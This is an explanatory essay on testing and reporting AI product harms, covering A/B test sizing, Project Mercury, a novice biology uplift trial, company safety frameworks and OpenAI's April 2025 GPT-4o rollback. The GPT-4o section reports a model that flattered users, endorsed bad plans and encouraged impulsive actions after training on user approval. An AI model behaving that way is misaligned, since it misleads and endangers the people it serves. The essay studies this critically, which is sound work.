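The 7.85 comes from her two standards and would be larger if she chose stricter ones. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0012, the part in square brackets is about 0.0027 and the squared difference is 0.00000009, so she needs about 235,000 users in each group. She should expect about 352 cases in the group with the old version and 282 in the group with the new one. She could then conclude that the new version prevented about 70 cases, but she couldn't tell which of the 352 people would have been spared.

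| Change she wants to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.15% to 0.075% | 31,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.12% | 235,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.135% | 990,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.12%, using a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity | 570,000 |
| 1.5% to 1.2% | 23,000 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many users. The classifier's mistakes more than double the number needed, because they add false cases to both groups and hide some of the real ones.

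A company the size of OpenAI can easily find half a million users. A start-up with 20,000 would expect 15 cases in one half of its users and 12 in the other. It could reliably detect an improvement only if the new version prevented about four fifths of the cases. If its analyst reports "no significant difference", the executive has learned almost nothing about whether the product is safe.

The start-up would do better to measure a more common outcome. About 1,600 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in the average score on a loneliness questionnaire. But an average can stay the same while a few people get much worse, so this test can't replace one that counts severe cases. Several small companies could also run the same experiment and combine their results, if their lawyers approve.

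### Harms that take months

Tests for slow harms must be even larger, because users quit along the way. If half quit within six months, the analyst must start with twice as many. Those who stay may also differ from those who quit. For example, a user made miserable by the chatbot might delete it in the second month and drop out of the data. The company will probably have replaced both versions before the test ends.

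One solution is a *holdout*, a small random group that doesn't get a feature for months or years while everyone else does. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a holdout that Facebook had kept for nine years, whose users saw no ads in their newsfeeds. It used a deactivation experiment to estimate how much 53,083 users valued Facebook, and found no significant difference between those with and without ads.

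A chatbot company could keep a similar group of users without features such as long-term memory or a romantic voice, but it should measure a different outcome. An experiment that asks how much money people would want for giving up a product treats a high amount as a sign of benefit, and dependent users might ask for the most.

### When is it wrong to randomize?

Volunteers in the MIT and British trials agreed to take part, whereas people in an ordinary A/B test usually don't know they are in one. If a company has good reason to think that a feature will drive some users towards suicide, it shouldn't give the feature to a random half of its users to confirm it. This objection is stronger if the users are children.

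Defenders of A/B tests reply that companies change their products all the time, and that an untested change exposes everyone to any harm it causes. This is a good argument if the company doesn't know whether the change is harmful and would otherwise release it, but not if the company already expects serious harm, because it could keep the old version.

A company that goes ahead can limit the number of people at risk. If ten million users stay on the old version for comparison, about 130,000 on the suspect version would be enough to detect a rise from 0.12% to 0.15%. The company could also exclude people who have already shown signs of distress, but it would then learn little about the users the executive is most worried about.

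The analyst should write a stopping rule before the test starts. If she checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Requiring roughly the 1.6% level at each check brings it back to 5%. If the first check found 60 cases on the suspect version and 35 on the old one, in groups of equal size, she would stop, because luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Many analysts would stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than this, because a false alarm only delays a feature.

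Simulated users let the analyst test a chatbot without exposing anyone to danger. A language model can play a suicidal teenager a thousand times, and the analyst can give both versions of the chatbot the same opening messages. This shows how the versions behave, but not whether either would cause a real teenager to become lonelier or stop sleeping.

### Testing the remedy instead

Researchers can also avoid deliberately exposing people to a suspected harm by testing a possible remedy. They give it to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and everyone keeps at least the protection they already have.

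This kind of test can show whether the product caused the harm only if the remedy removes the suspected cause. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* describes Project Daisy, in which Facebook and Instagram made the number of likes on a post less visible to relieve teenagers' stress about likes. If this change reduces their stress, the visible numbers were probably causing some of it. Offering a crisis line wouldn't test the cause in this way, because it may help people whatever made them suicidal.

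OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes tests of a remedy called *safety summaries*, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs from the same user. For example, a question about medicines may look ordinary without a note that the user wrote about wanting to die two days earlier. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context better within and across conversations.

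The company tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk cases. The table shows how much more often the model replied in the intended safe way.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after the change, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown. An improvement of 50% could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which leaves four failures in ten, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one. These examples assume a relative increase, but OpenAI may have meant percentage points.

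The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters because a false note that someone is suicidal could make ChatGPT treat that person's next innocent question as a warning sign. OpenAI also checked ordinary conversations for side effects and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

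These tests are decent evidence that the changes improved ChatGPT's replies in the cases OpenAI wrote. The published results don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the extra training, and they can't show whether fewer people came to harm. To find out whether harm fell, OpenAI would need an experiment with real users. If OpenAI is confident that the summaries help, withholding them from a random group is hard to justify, but it could introduce them country by country in a random order and compare the countries that have them with those that don't yet.

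### Project Mercury

The best-known dispute over a company's own causal research concerns Project Mercury, a Facebook deactivation study that Meta began in 2019 and worked on with the survey firm Nielsen. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a filing about the study that lawyers for American school districts made that November. According to Meta documents the lawyers obtained, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

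The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. They quote one employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another who feared that silence would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. They also say that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

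Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said the study had found only that people who already "believed using Facebook was bad for them" felt better after they stopped using it. He described the study as a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome such expectations before running a larger one, and said it ended because they couldn't.

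No jury tested these accounts in the first school district case set for trial. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in February 2026 to dismiss the claims of Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky. Meta settled with Breathitt in May, three and a half weeks before the trial date. About 1,200 other districts were pursuing similar claims, according to CNA's *Meta settles first US case over school costs*.

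In August Meta also agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle with most of the states, cutting short a separate trial (Los Angeles Times, *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). The company did not outright admit guilt (The New Republic, *Meta Caves With $17 Billion Settlement in Social Media Addiction Case*). At the end of October, thousands of lawsuits against social media companies, including some from school districts, were still pending (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). None of these settlements establishes whether the study's findings were right.

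### Was the doubt sound or convenient?

Stone's objection is valid, within limits. Researchers can't create a placebo version of Facebook, so everyone who stopped using it knew that they had stopped. After years of reading that social media is bad for them, people might well report feeling better within a week because they expect to. The same doubt applies to the trial in which people gave up AI assistants and became less lonely.

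But Stone goes too far when he says the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect" of using Facebook. Expectations could explain all of the improvement, some of it or hardly any. Even if only people who thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better, they might have thought so because Facebook really was bad for them.

The doubt also gave Meta a convenient reason to stop looking into a possible harm of its main product. The doubt may still be right, and ending a project after a failed pilot is normal. Stone's account would be more convincing if Meta could show that, before the results came in, it had written down what would count as failure. It also matters whether Meta would have thrown out the same study if people had felt worse without Facebook.

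A company that sincerely doubted the method could have tried a better one. It could have reduced notifications for a random group without telling them, so that they had no expectations about the effect, or asked a comparison group to give up another app with an equally bad reputation. It could have measured sleep from phone records as well as asking people how they felt. An analyst who raises a doubt about an unwelcome result should propose a study that would resolve it, with a cost and a date.

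Perfect evidence may never arrive. In NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch complain that the debate often stalls while people wait for "definitive proof". They separate two questions: whether ordinary use is safe for an individual teenager, and whether social media caused the rise in mental illness in the early 2010s. A company can decide what to do about a feature without explaining a national trend.

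It also matters who can publish the result. Outside researchers with a right to publish can stop a company from suppressing the result, though the company may still choose the questions. Meta worked with outside academics to study the 2020 American election, and Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company had no authority to restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the project's rigour, praised the studies but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

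Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst at Meta defended the opposite policy. He testified that the company shouldn't release its user research because he had seen from a famous leak how people could misinterpret and misrepresent it. He has a point, since a headline can present a one-week pilot as proof. But if Meta had published Project Mercury along with its objections, other researchers could have checked whether expectations explained the result.

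## How should an uncertain finding be reported to the people who decide?

A well-run experiment can end without a clear answer, and executives will still want a summary. The analyst may be able to write several accurate ones that would lead the executives to different decisions.

AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a safer kind of virus that can't replicate by itself.

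The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The researchers' main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). But the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, and the gap was widest in growing cells (69% with AI, 55% without).

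With only nine successes in total, luck matters a lot. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. It treated each task as partial evidence about the others and allowed for differences in skill between people. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect might therefore be anywhere from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

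### Three ways to write the same result

If the analyst wrote that the trial found no significant difference, an executive would probably conclude that the model was safe and release it without extra safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* similarly reported that AI provided "no significant uplift". (*Uplift* means the help people get from AI beyond what they could get elsewhere.) This is accurate, but "significant" has a technical meaning here. The trial's P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI made no difference.

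She could instead write that AI gave 1.4 times uplift. The executive might then think that a 40% increase was established and order expensive restrictions. He might also think that 40% more people could now make a virus, but the 1.4 figure is for a single typical task. For the whole core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 1.32 gives 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred people who try.

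Her third option is to write that there is about an 85% chance of some uplift on a typical task and a 13% chance that AI more than doubles success. The executive can then ask what a doubling might lead to and how much it would cost to guard against it. He would probably release the model with safeguards and ask for another test.

The 85% comes from Hong and colleagues' model, but the 13% also assumes that the uplift ratio is *log-normal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The ends of the 95% interval, 0.74 and 2.62, have natural logarithms of −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve is centered on 0.33. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.32. A doubling has a logarithm of 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the center, and 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives an 85% chance of a ratio above 1, which matches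 the published figure, so the assumption seems reasonable.

For the whole core sequence, there is a 78% chance of some uplift but only about a 7% chance of a doubling. An executive worried about someone making a complete virus should see these figures as well.

The third version is the best of the three, but it isn't neutral. The researchers chose the model after seeing that few people had finished, and a different model might give different chances. An executive who remembered only the 85% would also be more alarmed than the evidence justifies, because "some uplift" includes an improvement too small to matter.

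### What could the trial have missed?

Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. As with the small start-up's A/B test, the lack of a statistically significant difference here isn't evidence of safety. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

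The trial did provide evidence against very large effects. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict its results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues report that the forecast was for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. If the forecast for the AI group had been right, about 21 of its members would have finished, but only four did. One of the trial's researchers reports, in a post published by METR (2026), that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

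Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* strikes about the right balance. It claims "some confidence there was not a large effect" and says that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect's size precisely. The evidence against a large effect is the interval around the estimate, since the P value alone can't distinguish a trial that has ruled out a large effect from one that was too small to detect it.

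Companies still confuse an inconclusive result with evidence of no effect. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether its Beam model helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the result was not statistically significant and that the sample was small and had a significant outlier. From this it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

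A small sample with an outlier supports only the conclusion that the trial was inconclusive. Comparing two AI models also can't rule out uplift, because both might help a great deal. If the novices' plans scored very badly against Reflection's list of 14 things a workable plan needs, that would be some evidence that neither model helped enough to matter. But Reflection should then have based its conclusion on those scores. Reflection does list the study's limitations and say that the trial was only one input to its assessment.

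### Do the results apply to newer models?

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only partway through. These models are more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Reflection says it has begun early work on laboratory trials.

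The best reason to expect a different result now comes from a reanalysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND. For the paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the AI group's conversations and lab notebooks to find out why people had failed to assemble DNA.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces of DNA. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41% instead of 21%.

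Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that wrong advice may explain part of the low uplift, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would do, since people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, current models could help people more if bad advice held them back in 2025.

Other evidence suggests larger effects, at least on written and computer-based tasks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*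 (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as others on biology tasks done on a computer.

None of these figures can replace the 1.4, because writing a good plan is different from carrying it out. But an analyst advising on a 2026 model shouldn't present the 13% as if it applied to that model. The chance of a large effect is probably higher now, but no published trial shows by how much.

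### Probability words tied to numbers

Many executives would rather read "unlikely" than "13%", but people disagree about what such words mean. Two institutions have therefore defined them numerically: the American intelligence community, in a directive on analytic standards (ICD 203), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
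|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

The two scales describe the same finding differently. An 85% chance of some uplift is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" under the IPCC's scale. A 13% chance of a doubling is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 and "unlikely" under the IPCC's scale. The words also don't show whether a risk is acceptable. "Very unlikely" sounds reassuring, but a 13% chance of crashing would be unacceptable for a passenger flight.

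Even a published scale doesn't ensure that readers understand the words as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples of ordinary people from 24 countries, in 17 languages. People took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each phrase, people's interpretations moved closer to the official meanings, and the pattern held across samples and languages. An analyst who wants to use words should therefore give the range each time, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", instead of putting the scale in an appendix.

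Reporting a range seems to reduce trust only slightly, though some analysts leave it out because they fear it will make them look unsure of their work. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, and most of that loss came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

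These experiments tested members of the public, who didn't have to make a high-stakes decision. An executive under pressure might react differently, and people who trust a number may still use it badly. But the results give an analyst no good reason to hide an interval.

### How sure is she of the probability?

Suppose two analysts each report a 13% chance of a problem to an executive. One has studied thousands of similar launches, while the other has data from only one small trial of an older model. The executive should expect the second estimate to change much more when new evidence arrives, and so needs to know what evidence an estimate is based on.

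Both institutions deal with this by stating confidence separately from likelihood. The IPCC bases confidence on how good and how consistent the evidence is. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers can easily mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". Someone who reads "we have low confidence that the model gives large uplift" may think large uplift is improbable, when the analyst meant that she hardly knows how likely it is.

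For the biology trial, she might write: "For mid-2025 models, a doubling of success on a typical task is very unlikely (5–20%). We have moderate confidence in this estimate and low confidence that it applies to the new model." The trial was randomized and the judges were blinded, but few people finished. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the trial, although Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

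### From an estimate to a recommendation

An estimate doesn't tell anyone what to do until somebody compares the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it. Let p be the chance that a release causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm and D the cost of a delay that would prevent it. On average, delay is the cheaper choice when:

p × H > D, or equivalently H / D > 1 / p

If the chance of harm is 13% and a delay would prevent the harm, the delay is worth it when the harm would cost more than about 7.7 times as much as the delay. A delay that costs $20 million is worth it if the harm would cost more than about $154 million. If the delay would only halve the chance of harm, that threshold doubles to about $308 million.

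But the 13% from the trial is the chance that AI more than doubles success at a laboratory task, and most people who could do the task would never hurt anyone. Suppose uplift that large would lead to a serious attack in one case in 1,000, and smaller uplift would lead to none. Then the chance of a serious attack is 0.013%, and a $20 million delay is worth it only if the attack would cost more than about $154 billion. A bad pandemic could cost more than that, so the company might still be right to wait. Its decision depends mainly on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the trial didn't measure.

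Delaying a release costs the company money, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a release. An analyst who measures that harm only by the company's legal bills and lost customers will therefore recommend release too often.

### When is another test worth the wait?

An executive who dislikes both options will often ask for more research. More research is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. The analyst can estimate how much such a result would be worth.

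Suppose a new laboratory feature has a 13% chance of causing $200 million of harm. Withholding it for a year, while the company builds better safeguards, would cost $20 million. The expected cost of releasing it is $26 million (13% of $200 million), so without further evidence the company should withhold it. A perfect test would let the company withhold the feature only if it was dangerous, which would reduce the expected cost from $20 million to $2.6 million (13% of $20 million). The test would therefore be worth up to $17.4 million.

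Real tests make mistakes. The middle two rows below assume that a test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe features.

| Test | Expected cost of the decision | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $20 million | – |
| Detects 36% of dangerous features | $18.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Detects 80% of dangerous features | $8.2 million | $11.8 million |
| Perfect | $2.6 million | $17.4 million |

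The weak test is worth so little because a clean result would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 13% to about 9%. A clean result from the stronger test would lower it to about 3%.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. A test with a 36% chance of finding the danger wouldn't be worth that much to this company, though the real trial also informed many other people's decisions. A trial with four times as many participants could raise that chance to 80%. If its cost rose in proportion, to $7.6 million, it would still be worth the money. Waiting eight weeks for the result would cost another $3 million, leaving a net benefit of only about $1 million.

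In practice, the wait may be much longer. According to METR's post, the trial took four people more than a year of full attention, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post therefore proposes large trials of several models at once, about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. Finding people who can run such trials is apparently a bigger obstacle than money.

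Under the proposal, companies would release some models before the relevant trial had finished, but only where they could tighten their safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run their own copy, it can't take them back, so the trial would have to finish first. The post also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to develop.

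### When nobody can defend a probability

When the evidence is so thin that any single probability would be a guess, the analyst can instead work out the *break-even probability*, the point at which the decision changes. If delay costs $20 million and the harm would cost $2 billion, the break-even point is 1%. If everyone in the meeting thinks the chance is above 1%, they don't need to argue about whether it is 3% or 30%. If they disagree about whether it is above 1%, the analyst knows what to research next.

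She can also ask several informed people to write down their estimates before they hear one another's. The spread will show the executive how much they disagree, though agreement wouldn't prove them right. The forecasters in the biology trial expected far more people to finish in both groups than did. Because they had recorded numbers, everyone could see the error and correct for it.

An executive who can't choose between probability estimates can usually do better by choosing an option that is easy to reverse, such as giving the feature to a few thousand known users first, than by preparing for the worst case anyone can describe. Preparing for the worst case may make sense when the harm would be irreversible, but as a general rule it would prevent almost every release, because people can imagine a catastrophe for nearly any product.

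### A one-page memo

The memo below applies these ideas to an imaginary company, whose costs and launch date are invented.

> We must decide whether to open detailed laboratory help to all users when the new model launches on 1 March. In a 2025 trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people without it completed the core steps of making a virus. A later analysis suggests that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which implies about an 85% chance that AI helped at all and a 13% chance that it more than doubled success. We have low confidence that these figures apply to our model, which is newer and stronger. We have no measurements of our own model, skilled users, obtaining materials, carrying out the steps as one project, or the chance that anyone would use the help in an attack. The strongest contrary reading is that many people in the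 trial failed because the AI gave them wrong advice, and newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so AI could now help much more. We could (a) open the help to everyone, which has no direct cost, but we can't take back advice; (b) limit help with viruses to verified researchers, which costs about $3 million a year and will frustrate some honest scientists; or (c) withhold all detailed laboratory help for a year, which costs about $20 million. We recommend (b), together with a new trial of our model with its safeguards off. We would move to (c) if AI raised completion of the core steps by 15 percentage points or more, and to (a) if a trial large enough to detect a doubling put the top of the 95% interval for AI's effect on success below 1.5.

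If a report omits the section on what wasn't measured, an executive could reasonably assume that someone had tested the company's own model. The report should also describe the contrary reading of the finding in a way its supporters would consider fair, and the analyst can check this by showing the description to one of them.

The last section commits the company before the next result arrives, for the same reason that the analyst agreed in advance when to stop using the need rate.

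### Should the analyst recommend anything?

Some people think the memo should leave out the recommendation. The executives are accountable for the decision and know things the analyst doesn't, such as whether the company can manage a delay. An analyst who has publicly backed an option may also start to interpret new evidence in its favour. The IPCC takes this view and describes its reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The field of AI risk doesn't seem to have given the question much attention. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes communication and reporting to keep the survey's scope manageable.

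The argument for making a recommendation is that executives will draw a conclusion anyway, and they are more likely than the analyst to misinterpret the statistics. An executive who reads "no significant difference" without advice may well remove a safeguard. The analyst also influences the decision by choosing which figures and options to include, so leaving out a recommendation doesn't make her neutral. OpenAI, at least, expects its safety data scientists to make recommendations.

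The second argument seems stronger for a company, where the analyst may be the only person in the room who has read the study. But she should keep the estimate separate from the recommendation and show the costs she assumed, so that an executive who thinks a delay would cost $60 million can redo the calculation. The estimate shouldn't change just because he prefers a different option. If he rejects her recommendation, he should record his reasons, because the next trial may show which of them was right.

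## How do findings become decisions to release, limit or hold back a model?

Executives can reject an analyst's recommendation, but for some risks the company has promised in advance what it will do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A finding about user dependence, however, usually goes through ordinary product review, where the company weighs it against deadlines and user growth.

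At OpenAI, findings about catastrophic risks go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

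Each has two levels. A model is *High* if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model. A model is *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, but in September OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical for cyberattacks.

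Anthropic relies more on written argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is built around Risk Reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can go ahead even if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, but it can say so in the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report if the argument for going ahead rests partly on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what already exists.

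Google DeepMind's current Frontier Safety Framework is version 3.1, from April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the framework's main rule is that before broad release, an internal governance body must approve a *safety case*, a documented argument that a model is safe enough. Google DeepMind says its assessments include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

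| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document for a decision | Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Risk Report | Safety case |
| Who must approve | Senior leadership | Board and Trust, if the argument relies on marginal risk | Internal governance body |

### Why is there no threshold for dependence?

OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. That harm must be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

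Dependence would probably fail the last of these criteria, because it develops slowly and a company can change the model after noticing it. It might also fail the novelty criterion, since companion apps existed before 2021. It is harder to argue that dependence fails the severity criterion. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning. If a chatbot's replies led to the death of one in 500 of them, 2,400 people would die. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a harm can be very large without being sudden.

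The criteria make sense for a short list of catastrophes, but they leave OpenAI without a published level of dependence at which it must hold back a model, even though its standard safety tests cover emotional reliance. Frameworks differ on manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to OpenAI's announcement, its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is about its legal duties in California and the European Union, also covers harmful manipulation.

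### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented decision made by ordinary review is OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update, which it reversed within days. OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and the New York Times added employees' recollections in November 2025.

OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, several times to improve its personality and helpfulness. One of the changes in this update was an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

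Before release, the new model did well on offline evaluations. In a small A/B test, the users who tried it seemed to like it. According to the Times, they were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

Some of the expert testers whose job was to talk to the model told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had no measurement to check this impression against. It chose to rely on the favourable metrics over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

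The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. People soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is more dangerous than flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

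OpenAI then changed its rules and promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to build sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. These promises matter because they let OpenAI stop a launch over a problem that nobody can measure yet.

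### Would a better memo have stopped it?

The favourable results were much weaker evidence than they looked, because the company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter people would pass that test. More frequent visits are also ambiguous evidence, since people may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them.

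An analyst could have said all this in a few lines:

> Users in the A/B test preferred the new version, but we trained it on the same kind of approval and have not measured sycophancy. Several testers think the model's behaviour is off. The strongest contrary reading is that users like the same behaviour that bothers the testers. A week's delay would do little harm, because the current version works. We recommend delaying the release until we have compared how often the two versions endorse bad plans.

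The comparison would have taken little work. Suppose the analyst wrote 200 messages in which users describe a foolish plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine because they feel fine. If the old model endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22. This would have put a number on the testers' unease that could be considered alongside the A/B result.

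Whether the memo would have changed the decision depends on what the executives already knew, and accounts of that differ. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the model too eager to validate users, and had a channel for discussing sycophancy. If OpenAI's version is right, a memo that named the problem could have changed the decision. If the employees' version is right, staff had already identified the problem and the company still followed the metrics. In that case it needed a rule that gave the testers' objection some weight in the decision, which OpenAI adopted afterwards.

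### When a company "cannot rule out" a danger

OpenAI treated the absence of a measured problem as a reason to release GPT-4o. But for catastrophic risks, it sometimes takes precautions because its tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

This means a weak test leads to safeguards instead of release. The biology trial, for example, left a 13% chance that AI more than doubled novices' success at a typical task. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the model after such a trial, while one that needs to rule out a doubling would add safeguards. The second company would also have a good reason to pay for a larger trial, since it could remove the safeguards only with better evidence.

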